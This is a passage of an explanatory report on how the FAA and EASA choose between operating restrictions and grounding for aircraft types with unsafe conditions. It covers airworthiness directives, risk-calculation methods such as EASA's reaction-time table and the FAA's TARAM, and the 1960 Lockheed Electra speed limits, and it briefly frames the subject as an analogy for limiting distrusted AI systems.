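# Restricting an aircraft type instead of grounding it, and what the record suggests for suspect AI systems

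## What can an authority order when an aircraft type looks unsafe?

Aircraft designs sometimes have faults that nobody noticed before the aircraft entered service. A structural part may crack years early, or an engine component may wear faster than tests predicted, and by then several hundred aircraft may share the problem. The responsible aviation authority can ground the type, stopping all its normal flights until someone finds a remedy. It can also leave the type in service under an operating restriction, which is a binding limit on how, where or when the aircraft may fly, such as a lower maximum speed or a shorter permitted distance from an airport. Most faults never lead to a grounding. People who come to distrust an AI system already in use face a similar choice between switching it off and limiting what it may do.

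### The certificate and the directive

An aircraft type is allowed to fly on the basis of its type certificate, which is the authority's approval of the design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies Boeing's aircraft, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies Airbus's. Approval rests partly on forecasts, and EASA's guidance on defects gives several examples. Engineers predict how often components will fail, estimate metal fatigue from analysis backed by tests, and expect crews to have the skill to apply the procedures. Experience can prove any of these forecasts wrong, so an aircraft may meet every certification requirement and still be unsafe.

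The legal trigger for action is an "unsafe condition". EASA finds one when service experience, analysis or tests give factual evidence that an event may occur which would kill people, seriously injure someone on board, greatly reduce the safety margin, or give the crew so much work that they could not be relied on to do their jobs. The condition does not count as unsafe if such an event is as improbable as the certification rules require. An unacceptable danger to people on the ground also counts, as does a fault in equipment meant to help occupants survive a crash. A calculation can be enough evidence, so EASA can act before anyone has died.

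The authority responds to an unsafe condition by issuing an airworthiness directive (AD). eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the US government's online text of part 39 of its aviation regulations, defines ADs as legally enforceable rules for aircraft, engines, propellers and appliances. Before issuing one, the FAA must find that an unsafe condition exists in the product and that the same condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. A defect confined to one badly built aircraft therefore needs a different remedy. The European rule, 21.A.3B, sets the same two tests and requires EASA to act when both are met. Each European AD must state the unsafe condition, the aircraft affected, the action required, the time allowed and the date of entry into force.

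EASA and the FAA both depend on manufacturers. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer must report a possible unsafe condition within 72 hours of identifying it. When an AD is due, the manufacturer must also propose the corrective action, which EASA then approves. In a draft revision of the *Airworthiness Directives Manual*, its handbook for staff who write ADs, the FAA accepts that some of the facts it needs can come only from the manufacturer or the operators, and it forbids staff to show those parties a draft of the order.

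An AD can do more than order repairs. Under Part 39, it can require inspections, set "conditions and limitations you must comply with", and order any other action needed to resolve the unsafe condition. An older version of the rule was plainer, providing for limitations "under which those products may continue to be operated". The *Summary Sheet* (2011) of the Airworthiness Directive Implementation Aviation Rulemaking Committee, a joint FAA and industry panel, preserves that wording. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN aviation agency, uses nearly the same words in its definition of an AD, which the reference site SKYbrary reproduces in *Airworthiness Directive*.

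The European text is a little less direct. Rule 21.A.3B refers only to "actions" that restore an acceptable level of safety, and the limitations appear in the attached guidance. There, EASA tells engineers who want to avoid a grounding to start with every measure that might reduce the danger, including inspections, crew drills, route restrictions and other limits. They then estimate the remaining risk and compare it with numerical ceilings. The guidance justifies trying restrictions on the grounds that EASA has a duty to provide the public with air services and should weigh the drawbacks of curtailing them.

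Under US law, each flight that breaches an AD is a separate violation. A majority of the 2011 panel held that an aircraft must satisfy the AD every time it flies. One member disagreed, holding that an operator who had once done the required work could no longer violate part 39, even if the aircraft later no longer met the requirement. An operating restriction clearly applies to every flight, because there is no single job to finish and the crew can comply only by staying inside the limit each time. European law also forbids anyone to operate an aircraft in breach of an applicable AD, unless the authorities have agreed otherwise.

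### Who issues the order, and how fast

The country whose authority oversees a design is its state of design, and it normally acts first on a defect. EASA fills that role for EU designs. The country where an individual aircraft is registered then decides which airworthiness directives (ADs) apply to that aircraft, and enforces them. Most countries follow the state of design, according to EASA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, a set of answers to operators' questions. EASA automatically adopts ADs from a foreign state of design on the day they take effect unless it publishes a different decision, so it can be stricter than the FAA about a Boeing. The FAA can also act alone on a foreign design, but its staff must contact the other authority early in the investigation and explain in the AD why the FAA acted alone.

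CFM International's engines are a joint French and American product, so they have two states of design. The FAA and EASA each publish ADs for them, and the requirements sometimes differ, so an operator who has complied with one agency's AD may not have complied with the other's.

Under the FAA's May 2025 order, *Airworthiness Directives*, the Aircraft Certification Service issues ADs and the agency's lawyers approve their form and legality. The ordinary procedure is slow because the FAA publishes a proposal, takes public comments for at least 30 days, and then writes a final rule. When waiting would endanger people, the FAA may skip the proposal and publish a rule that takes effect without prior comment.

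An emergency AD is quicker still. The FAA uses it when the danger to flight is immediate and publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, would take too long. Staff must send it out within 24 hours of receiving the signed order. It binds only those who have received it, so the FAA must publish an identical version within 30 days to bind everyone else. EASA staff told operators at a workshop that, as a rule of thumb, they consider an emergency AD whenever the time allowed for compliance is under 25 flights, 25 flying hours or 30 days. They apply this loosely, because 50 hours on a long-range airliner may be only four or five flights, while the owner of a light aircraft might need two years to fly 25 hours.

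### From a bulletin to a suspended certificate

The measures available run roughly from mild to strict as follows.

| Measure | What it means |
|---|---|
| Advisory bulletin | The manufacturer or the authority recommends a step, and operators may decline it. |
| Inspection at intervals | Operators look for the defect every so many flights, hours or months, and deal with what they find. |
| Changed pilot procedure | Crews operate a system, or respond to a failure, in a new way. |
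| Limit on operation | Crews keep within a narrower range of speed, thrust, altitude, load, route or weather. |
| Repair by a deadline | Operators modify the aircraft or replace a part within a set time, and may fly it until then. |
| Inspection before next flight | Each aircraft stays on the ground until it has passed a check. |
| Grounding | No aircraft of the type makes a normal flight. |
| Suspension of the type certificate | The authority withdraws its approval of the design for a time, and with it the basis on which every aircraft of the type flies. |

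The order of the rows is approximate. An inspection every 25 hours may burden an airline far more than a repair due in three years, and one AD often combines several measures. The biggest legal difference is between the first row and the rest. A service bulletin is the manufacturer's own instruction, and it isn't binding until an AD requires it, even if the manufacturer labels it "mandatory". EASA discourages that use of the word but has no legal means to prevent it. EASA's safety information bulletins are also advisory.

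The orders in the middle rows rely largely on deadlines. The FAA's engineers set a threshold, the point in an aircraft's life by which the owner must act. If cracks appear at 10,000 landings, they might require the first inspection before 5,000. Some aircraft will already have passed that point when the AD takes effect and would be grounded at once, so the engineers add a grace period based on the urgency of the defect, the supply of spare parts and the airlines' maintenance schedules. The draft manual says the grace period is meant to avoid grounding aircraft unnecessarily.

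### How a limit reaches the cockpit

A limit on speed or altitude usually involves no new hardware. It is imposed by changing the aircraft flight manual, the approved book of procedures and limits for the type. Pilots must follow the manual's "Limitations" section, and according to the FAA, only an AD can force a change to that section on aircraft already in service. The same sentence placed elsewhere in the manual, for instance as a warning, is only advice.

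The operator only has to insert the new flight manual page, fit a placard in the cockpit if the AD calls for one, and record the change. The FAA can let a pilot do this without a mechanic, and an emergency AD can make the change binding within days. Ordinary ADs take longer. For example, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Dassault Aviation Airplanes* (2026) requires a flight manual revision for certain Falcon 2000EX business jets. One of these aircraft had simultaneously lost the main electrical circuits fed by two generators after the crew extended the flaps on approach.

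New crew instructions are quick and cheap to issue, but they leave the defect in place. Safety then depends on a crew who know the new manual page and can act on it under pressure, and the instructions issued for the Boeing 737 MAX fell short there.

### Interim action

The FAA calls many restrictions "interim action", meaning that it expects to replace them once it knows the cause or has a better remedy. The AD must say so, so that operators know another order may follow. The manufacturer may still be designing a modification, or the FAA may not yet understand the defect. In the second case, the FAA requires operators to report what their inspections find, normally within 10 days under an emergency AD or another urgent rule that skips prior comment, and within 30 days under any other AD. The interim order is then partly a way to gather evidence from the fleet, and the FAA does not have to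 issue a second order if the evidence does not support one.

US administrative law gives the FAA a further reason to work in two steps. The agency may skip public comment only for requirements that cannot wait. If a speed limit is urgent but the permanent modification will take airlines two years, the emergency AD can normally impose only the speed limit, and the modification has to go through the ordinary procedure. Adding the long-term repair to the urgent order is forbidden, and staff call it "bootstrapping". So when the FAA first issues a restriction alone, it may already have decided on the repair.

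A "terminating action" ends an interim measure. An example is a redesigned part that makes repeated inspections or a flight manual limit unnecessary. The FAA requires a terminating action when removing the source of the problem gives better long-term safety. When it judges that the inspections or special procedures are adequate for the long term, the terminating action is optional, and an operator can keep operating under the restriction indefinitely.

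### Ways to soften an order

An operator who cannot or would rather not do exactly what an AD requires may propose an alternative method of compliance, as may anyone else. Under the eCFR text of part 39, the alternative must provide an acceptable level of safety, and the applicant needs approval from the FAA manager responsible for that AD before using it. EASA asks for safety equivalent to the original requirement's, and an application may concern a single paragraph of the AD.

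The US and European systems differ on requests for more time. Under Part 39, an applicant can propose a longer deadline like any other change. EASA does not accept an extension alone as an alternative method of compliance for an individual aircraft; the applicant must also offer a compensating measure. National authorities in Europe can still grant temporary exemptions when an operator faces urgent circumstances it could not have foreseen.

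Unless an AD rules it out, US rules allow an operator to fly an aircraft stranded far from a hangar to a place where mechanics can do the required work. The operator flies under standing authority or a special flight permit, commonly called a ferry permit. The FAA may attach conditions, or refuse if it decides the aircraft can't be moved safely. Under EASA's guidance, a ferry flight may be possible even when a defect is too dangerous for normal service, with special authorisation and an empty aircraft.

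### When an order to inspect is a grounding

The FAA generally stops a type by issuing an airworthiness directive (AD), the same instrument it uses for a cracked bracket, though staff must get approval from the head of the certification service before releasing an AD that grounds aircraft. The word "grounding" does not occur in part 39. Whether an AD amounts to a grounding depends on what an operator must do before the next take-off and whether anyone can do it yet.

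In November 2025 the left engine of a UPS MD-11 freighter and the pylon that held it to the wing came off during take-off, and the aircraft crashed. The FAA responded with *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), which prohibited further flight of every MD-11 until operators had inspected the aircraft and made any corrections "using a method approved by the FAA". An aircraft that passed inspection could fly, but no operator could comply until the FAA had approved a method, so in practice the order grounded every MD-11. Bloomberg Law's *FAA Says Cause of UPS Jet’s Engine, Pylon Detachment Under Probe* (2025) reported it as a grounding. The FAA soon extended the order to the related MD-10 and several versions of the DC-10, and described the wider order as an interim measure, according to AVweb's *FAA Expands MD-11 Grounding to DC-10 and MD-10*. The German trade site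 aero.de reported in *MD-11-Grounding belastet Fedex* (2026) that the flight ban had still weighed on FedEx in its fourth fiscal quarter, which runs from March to May.

A shortage of parts can also ground an aircraft. If an AD requires a part to be replaced before further flight and the manufacturer has none to sell, the aircraft cannot fly. The FAA tells its engineers to weigh the supply of parts against the danger of waiting, and to accept a grounding if they cannot keep the risk acceptable until the parts arrive.

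In 2026, the FAA ordered inspections of 737 Max jets after cracks were found on some of them in a structural reinforcement around the forward service door. The order covers an estimated 471 US-registered aircraft. Airlines inspect each aircraft on a schedule that depends on how much it has flown, and they take it out of service for repair only if they find a crack. CNN's *FAA orders inspection of hundreds of 737 Max jets for cracks* (2026) reports that the FAA did not ground the type because the inspection intervals give airlines several chances to find a crack before it can weaken the structure.

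## How do authorities calculate whether a restriction is enough?

The FAA's 2026 order on cracks around the forward service door of the 737 Max, which CNN reported, let the jets keep flying because repeated inspections should find a crack before it weakens the structure. Engineers usually try to quantify such judgements. They estimate how often the defect would bring down an aircraft and how far a restriction would lower that rate, then compare the remaining risk with a limit. EASA and the FAA both publish their limits, but EASA mainly restricts the chance of losing each aircraft, while the FAA puts more weight on expected deaths across the fleet, so they can reach different conclusions about the same defect.

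### EASA's allowance for defects

For large airliners, EASA starts from a target of no more than one catastrophe per 10 million flying hours caused by faults in the aircraft, rather than by how people operate it. Fatal accidents from all causes happen about once per million hours, ten times the target rate.

An aircraft with an uncorrected defect will exceed the risk target for a while, and EASA had to decide how much excess to tolerate. Spending a tenth of its life at ten times the normal risk would roughly double an aircraft's average lifetime risk, which EASA thought might not be in the public interest. It preferred to let defects add about a third to the risk of the basic design. Three quarters of the target therefore covers the design, and the remaining quarter covers defects found in service.

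EASA assumes an aircraft flies 60,000 hours over its life. At one catastrophe per 10 million hours, it has a 0.6% chance of suffering one in that time. The allowance is a quarter of that, or 0.15%. EASA expects up to ten episodes in which airlines have to correct a newly discovered defect, so each episode may use up a tenth of the allowance, which is 0.015%, or 1.5 in 10,000.

These inputs are less certain than the result makes them appear. EASA gives no source for the ten episodes beyond an unnamed investigation, and it describes the one-third increase as "probably" acceptable. A regulator who expected twenty episodes instead of ten would halve every resulting time limit.

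### From a catastrophe rate to a deadline

The catastrophe rate is the estimated chance per flight hour that the defect destroys the aircraft. Dividing 1.5 in 10,000 by that rate gives the reaction time, the average flying time within which airlines should correct the defect. EASA tabulates the results and converts them to calendar time for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year.

| Catastrophe rate per flight hour | Average reaction time | On the calendar |
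|---|---|---|
| 4 in 100 million | 3,750 hours | 15 months |
| 5 in 100 million | 3,000 hours | 12 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,500 hours | 6 months |
| 2 in 10 million | 750 hours | 3 months |
| 5 in 10 million | 300 hours | 6 weeks |
| 1 in a million | 150 hours | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15 hours | Return to base |

Without a further limit, the formula would allow an aircraft with a 1 in 1,000 chance per hour of destruction to fly for nine minutes. EASA therefore adds a cut-off at 2 in a million per hour, twenty times the target. A defect at that rate is twice as dangerous as all other possible causes of a fatal accident on the flight combined. Above the cut-off, EASA writes, "grounding appears to be the only alternative", except perhaps for specially authorised flights to bring empty aircraft home. The last row of the table is above the cut-off, so it reads "return to base".

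Suppose a part has a 1 in a million chance per hour of failing and bringing down the aircraft, and the manufacturer needs four months to produce a replacement. The reaction time is only 150 hours, or about three weeks, so the airlines would have to park the fleet. Now suppose a lower speed limit cuts the rate to 1 in 10 million. The reaction time becomes 1,500 hours, or about six months, and the aircraft can fly until the parts arrive. But if the airlines use all of that time, they run the same total risk as before, because 150 hours at the higher rate and 1,500 hours at the lower one both come to 1.5 in 10,000.

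A worse defect needs a far more effective restriction. If the danger is 10 in a million per hour, halving it would not change the decision, because 5 in a million is still above the cut-off. A fivefold reduction just reaches the cut-off and permits 75 hours of flying, or about nine days. To keep the type in service for a year while the manufacturer redesigns the part, the restriction would have to reduce the danger by a factor of 200. An authority would want good evidence of a reduction that large.

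The reaction times in the table are averages over the affected aircraft. If airlines repair the aircraft at a steady pace, the last one may fly unrepaired for almost twice the average.

### The cap for large fleets

A risk of 1.5 in 10,000 per aircraft means a 1.5% chance of a catastrophe across 100 aircraft and about 15% across 1,000. EASA therefore also requires the expected number of catastrophes in the affected fleet to stay at or below 0.1 over the whole repair period. This cap sets the deadline for fleets of more than 667 aircraft (0.1 ÷ 0.00015), while the table sets it for smaller fleets.

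A fleet of 2,000 aircraft with a defect that causes a catastrophe at a rate of 1 in 10 million per flight hour would have 0.0002 expected catastrophes for every hour that each aircraft flies. It would reach 0.1 expected catastrophes after 500 hours per aircraft, while the table alone would allow 1,500. At a rate of 1 in a million, the limit would be 50 hours instead of 150. A restriction that cuts the rate tenfold would still multiply the available time by ten, but the time being multiplied is shorter than the table gives.

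EASA does not let engineers make a defect look milder by averaging its risk over aircraft that don't have it. If 50 aircraft are known to contain a bad part, the calculation covers only those 50. Engineers may average the risk over the whole fleet only when they know a bad part exists but can't tell which aircraft has it.

EASA uses a looser scale for failures that its certification rules class as hazardous, one step below catastrophic. The rules permit each such failure once in 10 million flight hours, compared with once in a billion for a catastrophic one. The cut-off rises to 2 in 10,000 per hour, and the fleet cap rises to 0.5 expected events.

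### Restriction first, calculation second

EASA's engineers first apply every useful restriction, then compare the rate that remains for the aircraft still exposed with the table and the fleet cap. The order matters because an engineer who calculated the rate first might find 1 in 100,000 and ground the type without asking whether the fault was dangerous only on certain routes.

It also means that the decision depends on how well an untried restriction will work. Engineers may have years of service records for the part that fails, but they have none for a new limit. Suppose the defect starts at 1 in a million and they assume that a new crew drill will save the aircraft nine times in ten. The reaction time rises from 150 hours to 1,500. If the drill works only half the time, the reaction time should have been 300 hours, and a fleet that flies for 1,500 uses five times its allowance. EASA asks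 for "reasonably cautious assumptions", which gives some protection but leaves engineers to decide what is reasonable.

EASA's staff should weigh the drawbacks of curtailing air services, but they may not accept any option that leads to a significant long-term breach of the 1 in 10 million target, however favourable its costs. EASA treats the reaction time as a theoretical maximum and a starting point for judgement. It doesn't want airlines to use the table to excuse delay when they could act sooner without great expense or disruption.

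The manufacturer often makes the first calculation. EASA expects it to follow up within 30 days of reporting a possible unsafe condition. The follow-up should include a risk assessment that either supports safe operation until a remedy is ready or shows that immediate measures are needed until the manufacturer can refine its figures.

### How the FAA counts expected deaths

The FAA long had no formal method of this kind for airliners, apart from their engines. According to the draft policy statement FAA's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, its staff relied on engineering judgement and, loosely, on guidance written for certifying new designs. In November 2011 the agency introduced the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The draft of a new edition, FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, gives this formula for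 faults that are equally likely at any age:

**Expected deaths = F × U × Σ × T × CP × FIR × EO**

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F | How often the fault occurs per flight hour |
| U | Hours that each aircraft flies per day |
| Σ | Number of affected aircraft, normally worldwide |
| T | Number of days |
| CP | Conditional probability that the fault, once it occurs, leads to an unsafe outcome such as a crash |
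| FIR | Fatal injury ratio: deaths per person exposed in past events of that kind |
| EO | Exposed occupants, usually everyone on a full aircraft |

Multiplying the first four terms gives the expected number of times the fault will occur. Multiplying that by CP gives the expected number of crashes, and multiplying by the last two terms gives the expected number of deaths. To calculate the risk of death per flight hour for one person aboard, the FAA uses only F × CP × FIR.

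Engineers run the calculation twice. The first run covers the fleet's remaining life, assuming the FAA orders nothing, and helps decide whether there is a safety issue. The second covers the control program, meaning the actions and timetable for correcting an unsafe condition while the fleet keeps flying. The program period starts when an FAA review board decides that action must be mandatory. It includes the time to design the remedy, write the AD and make the parts, plus the average time operators take to fit them.

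| What the FAA estimates | Guideline | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths over the fleet's remaining life, with no order | 3 | Whether there is a safety issue |
| Individual risk, with no order | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | Whether there is a safety issue |
| Deaths during the control program | 3, or 1 where the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident | Whether the program is fast enough |
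| Individual risk during the control program | 1 in a million per flight hour | Above it, consider urgent action and minimise passenger flights |
| Individual risk during the control program | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | Above it, no commercial passenger service for any period |

For aircraft with fewer than 150 people aboard, the FAA uses "weighted events" instead of deaths. These are expected crashes multiplied by the fatal injury ratio. The guideline of 3 deaths becomes 0.02 weighted events, and 1 death becomes 0.0067. The two sets of limits are equivalent at 150 occupants, since 3 divided by 150 is 0.02. Without the switch, a ten-seat business jet could have 0.3 expected crashes with no survivors before it reached the guideline of 3 deaths.

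The FAA says these figures are "not risk thresholds that limit or compel safety action". Its review board may weigh other factors, though risk should come first. No figure triggers a grounding automatically. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review by a committee of outside experts, found that engineers have no specific threshold for recommending a grounding, and argued that they should not have one. Only the FAA's Administrator can decide to ground an aircraft. The individual limit of 1 in 100,000 comes closest to a threshold, because an airliner that exceeds it may not carry passengers for any period, which in effect removes it from airline service.

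### How the two sets of limits compare

Suppose 500 airliners each carry 150 people and fly 8 hours a day, and a defect has a 1 in a million chance per flight hour of causing a crash that kills everyone aboard. The fleet flies 4,000 hours a day, so the expected toll is 0.6 deaths a day, which reaches the FAA's guideline of three deaths after five days. Each aircraft would take almost 19 days to fly the 150 hours EASA allows. A restriction that cuts the crash rate tenfold would extend these periods to 50 days under the FAA's guideline and about six months under EASA's table, so the FAA is much stricter for a fleet of this size.

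EASA is stricter than the FAA about the danger of a single flight. EASA's cut-off is 2 catastrophes per million hours, while the FAA's highest limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance of death per hour for each person aboard. Even if every catastrophe kills everyone aboard, the FAA's limit allows five times as many per hour. At rates between the two limits, EASA's guidance points to a grounding, while the FAA's draft tells staff to consider urgent action and keep passenger flying to a practical minimum.

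The agencies also ask for different kinds of estimate. EASA asks for reasonable caution, while the FAA tells its engineers to use their best estimate and forbids them to inflate it for uncertainty. The FAA reasons that exaggerated risks could divert limited staff from worse problems, but it also warns against unrealistic optimism. An engineer following EASA's guidance would therefore probably enter a higher rate from the same evidence, which closes part of the gap between 5 days and 19.

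### Where a restriction enters the formula

In TARAM, a restriction lowers one or more of the terms. A limit on thrust may lower F, because the part fails less often under less stress. Keeping aircraft near an airport lowers CP, because a failure is less likely to end in a crash, but it does not affect F. Carrying only cargo lowers EO. The FAA wants its engineers to understand the whole sequence of events from fault to crash, partly because the best corrective action sometimes prevents a later event without fixing the original fault.

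When the FAA orders a restriction as interim action, the analyst calculates the remaining risk and the number of days before the fleet would reach the guideline. That is the time available to develop and fit the permanent repair.

Some flights can be dangerous even when the average risk is acceptable. If a known condition, such as heavy loading or a second, undetected failure, makes some flights riskier, the analyst should calculate individual risk for those flights, provided at least ten are likely to take place. The FAA does not allow analysts to construct a worst case by combining every condition that could in theory coincide. This part of the method suits restrictions well because a limit can prohibit exactly the flights whose risk exceeds the guideline.

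Metal fatigue needs a different calculation, since an old part is more likely to fail than a new one. The FAA replaces the first four terms with ND × DA. DA is the number of aircraft that would develop the failure in the period if nobody noticed the damage, and ND is the chance that nobody does. To find DA, analysts usually assume that the share of parts that have failed by age t is

**F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/η)^β]**

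This is the Weibull distribution, in which η is a characteristic life and β describes how steeply the danger grows with age. For each aircraft that has survived to age t, the chance of failure during a further period Δt is

**[F(t + Δt) − F(t)] ÷ [1 − F(t)]**

and the sum over the fleet is DA. For aluminium structure the FAA accepts a β of 4. The failure rate then rises with the cube of age, so that of two aircraft, one twice as old as the other, the older is eight times as likely to fail on its next flight.

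Added inspections lower ND. In an invented example in the handbook, ground staff found wing cracks in three old freighters because fuel was seeping out. The analyst sets ND at 0.05, meaning that one crack in 20 is missed. The FAA warns against assuming a much higher figure without cause, because crews and mechanics have historically found almost all fatigue cracks before an accident.

If a fault has never occurred, engineers may estimate its rate by dividing 0.693 by the hours flown so far. At that rate, there would have been a 50% chance of seeing no faults in those hours. This convention supplies a number for the formula, but it doesn't settle how much accident-free flying can prove.

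Authorities may impose the most urgent restrictions before doing any of these calculations. According to the National Academies, the FAA makes a quick qualitative assessment after an incident, and if the danger looks immediate, it issues an order and runs the full analysis later.

### An example that turns on a guess

The FAA handbook also gives an invented example of a fault that is equally likely at any age. A control unit for passenger entertainment on an aircraft that carries 78 people has short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flight hours, so F is about one per million flight hours. One of the nine short circuits burned through the unit's casing. The analyst supposes that one in 20 burn-throughs would start an uncontrolled fire, and that nine in ten such fires would end in a crash. Multiplying 1/9 by 1/20 by 9/10 gives a CP of 0.005. The fatal injury ratio for an uncontrolled crash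 is 0.68.

The type will fly for another 33 years, with an average of 335 aircraft each flying 2.1 hours a day. The formula gives 0.03 weighted events over that time, above the guideline of 0.02, so the analyst recommends an AD. The control program would take two years on average. In that time, the fleet of 562 aircraft would accumulate only 0.003 weighted events, so no aircraft needs to be restricted or grounded while the airlines fit new circuit boards.

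The figure of one fire in 20 burn-throughs is an engineering judgement, made after discussion with senior colleagues, and the draft is inconsistent about it. The worksheet for the same example lists the chance as 1 in 4, which makes the lifetime risk 0.15 and the risk during the control program 0.015. A comment in the worksheet describes the program's risk as "very close to the guideline", which fits 0.015 but not 0.003. Presumably someone revised the estimate and missed a few entries. This one guess about fires changes the answer fivefold, and the calculation for a real defect could easily include several such guesses.

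### The 2011 edition and the 2025 draft

The FAA opened the new handbook and its policy statement to public comment in March 2025, according to *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (Dickstein, 2025), written for members of an aircraft parts trade association. The FAA does not seem to have issued final versions. The policy statement still has "DRAFT" in place of a date, and the handbook has a blank for the day of issue. The 2011 edition, which the new handbook would cancel, is therefore presumably still in force.

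The numbers in the two editions are similar. In the 2011 table, which the National Academies reprinted in part, the guideline for a fleet's remaining life was 0.02 weighted events for types used mainly in passenger service and 0.04 for others. The limits on individual risk were the same as in the draft, and the FAA labelled the highest one "Not Airworthy". The guideline for a control program was three deaths. The draft's stricter guideline of one death, meant to prevent a second catastrophe, does not appear in the reprinted table. If it is new, it would matter most after a crash whose cause could recur, because it cuts the time available for a remedy by two-thirds.

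TARAM does not cover engines. The FAA uses Advisory Circular 39-8 for engines and for the small auxiliary power units that supply electricity and air. This older document has its own method for identifying, ranking and resolving unsafe conditions, and the draft policy does not change it. Small aeroplanes, helicopters and propellers also have separate methods.

### The National Academies' criticisms

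The National Academies committee accepted the basic design of TARAM, including its causal chains and definitions of risk. Its main complaint was about uncertainty. It found that the FAA's decision guidance used only point estimates, meaning single best figures with no range around them. Analysts sometimes tested an extreme value for one input, but they did this at their own discretion, and changing one input at a time can miss cases in which several errors combine to push the risk over the guideline.

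Uncertainty becomes a problem when the estimate is near the guideline. If the best estimate is 0.015 weighted events and the plausible range is 0.003 to 0.08, comparing it with the guideline of 0.02 does little to show whether the risk is within the guideline. The committee suggested that in such cases the FAA either collect more data or rely more on other principles, such as safety margins and backups. To supply the missing ranges, the National Academies recommended drawing random values for all the inputs together many times and calculating the risk for each draw, which produces a range of results.

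The National Academies also found that the FAA had no documented process for independently reviewing TARAM results or the decisions based on them. Most manufacturers of large aircraft use all or part of the method under agreements with the FAA, so a manufacturer may help estimate the danger of its own product with no documented requirement that an outsider check the work. The National Academies compared this with the practice of the US nuclear regulator, which assesses its own oversight program every year and has also had outside bodies evaluate it. They found no guidance on when to add together the risks of several defects in one aircraft type, whereas EASA's method includes an allowance for ten.

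The committee also worried about TARAM's upkeep. The accident rates behind the 2011 guidelines came from 2002 to 2006, and after a retirement the FAA had only one TARAM expert left. The National Academies asked the FAA to appoint several experts within six months. Other recommendations had deadlines of up to 18 months, all of which had passed when the FAA published its draft in 2025.

The draft handbook addresses part of the criticism. The FAA now recommends a sensitivity study, with high and low values for doubtful inputs, when uncertainty is high, when the outcome would be severe, or when the estimate is above two thirds of the guideline. But it advises analysts to vary only one or two inputs, and not to set every doubtful input to its high value at once, because decision-makers might then focus on an unrealistic worst case. That concern is fair, but it doesn't answer the committee's objection,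 since repeatedly drawing all the inputs at random would show how likely the bad combinations are.

The draft has no section on independent review. Analysts must instead check their own results against history, for instance by testing whether the same inputs would have predicted past accidents. The National Academies had judged this kind of check infeasible in most cases, because a new design has flown too little and a rare failure leaves too few events to compare.

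For restrictions, the most serious gap in TARAM may be how it treats people and software. The National Academies found that it had no mechanism for properly assessing how reliably crews will act, and no documented way to estimate the probability of software errors. Other industries have methods for both, though the committee thought the software methods needed more research. When a restriction consists of a new crew procedure, the chance that pilots will carry it out correctly is a direct input to CP, as it was in the FAA's December 2018 estimate for the 737 MAX. The draft handbook says analysts might vary human reliability in a sensitivity study, but has no section on how to estimate it.

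## Can limits on speed, thrust and altitude work before the cause is known?

EASA's and the FAA's formulas require an estimate of how often a fault leads to a crash, which may not be possible in the first days after an accident. But investigators usually know how fast and how high the aircraft was flying, and how hard its engines were working. The authority can prohibit flight under those conditions and let the type keep flying otherwise, in the hope that the fault has an effect only under the prohibited conditions.

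Failures at cruising speed are weak evidence that speed is involved, because an airliner spends most of its time at that speed and a fault unrelated to speed will usually appear there too. Even if the authority has picked the right circumstance to restrict, it may set the limit too close to the danger, or a part may have cracked before the limit took effect.

Two authorities restricted an aircraft type before they knew why it was failing. In 1960 the FAA limited the Lockheed Electra's speed after two of them lost a wing, and in 2019 Transport Canada limited the Airbus A220's thrust at high altitude after three engine failures. No Electra lost a wing to the same fault under the final speed limit, but an A220 engine did fail under the thrust limit.

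### The Lockheed Electra, 1960

The Electra was an airliner with four turboprops (turbine engines that drive propellers). On 29 September 1959, a Braniff Airways Electra lost its left wing at night near Buffalo, Texas, and all 34 people aboard died. On 17 March 1960, a Northwest Airlines Electra lost its right wing near Cannelton, Indiana, and 63 people died. Investigators had not yet explained the first crash when the second happened.

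The Electra had already flown under a speed limit once, and that time the engineers knew what they were guarding against. Soon after the first deliveries, Lockheed's test pilots dived one through turbulence, and it came back with missing rivet heads and a buckle in the wing, according to the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1961) on the Indiana crash. The Board investigated US air accidents at the time. Lockheed traced the damage to twisting of the wing, and airlines flew the aircraft more slowly until the company had reinforced it.

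On 20 March 1960, three days after the Indiana crash, the FAA, then called the Federal Aviation Agency, temporarily cut the Electra's maximum cruising speed from 324 knots to 275. The limit did not work, because both the Braniff and Northwest crews could have flown just as they did without breaking it. The Braniff flight engineer had logged exactly 275 knots nine minutes before the wing failed, and the Civil Aeronautics Board later calculated from the scatter of the wreckage that the Northwest aircraft broke up at about 260.

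The FAA corrected the mistake within a week. On 22 March its staff met Lockheed, the engine maker, the airlines, NASA and the Board, and they came to believe that both aircraft had been flying at or near 275 knots. On 25 March the FAA lowered the limit to 225 knots, with an absolute maximum of 245, to provide a proper margin. It issued several other orders the same day, which together covered most of the explanations an engineer might have suspected.

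| Order of 25 March 1960 | Danger it could guard against | What investigators later found |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise at no more than 225 knots | Any structural failure that air loads make worse | Airspeed helped determine whether the fatal oscillation could grow |
| Switch off the autopilot until modified | A malfunction that moves the controls violently | Tests on a mock-up of the elevator controls produced nothing hazardous |
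| Follow Lockheed's refuelling procedure | Excess fuel pressure, which had deformed an Electra wing before | The damage to the Northwest wing did not fit this explanation |
| Turn a propeller's blades edge-on to the airflow if its torque gauge reads zero or full scale | A failing engine or propeller drive | No engine showed a malfunction that contributed to the crash |
| Inspect the wings and elevators within 30 days | Damage hidden inside the structure | Hidden damage was probable on the Northwest aircraft, but unproven |

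Unlike the other orders, the speed limit did not depend on one diagnosis. The force of the air on a structure grows roughly with the square of airspeed, so slowing from 275 knots to 225 cuts it by a third, and gusts also load the wing less. Flying slower would help against many kinds of structural failure, but not all, and the FAA could not say how much it would help.

### The Board's advice to ground the Electra

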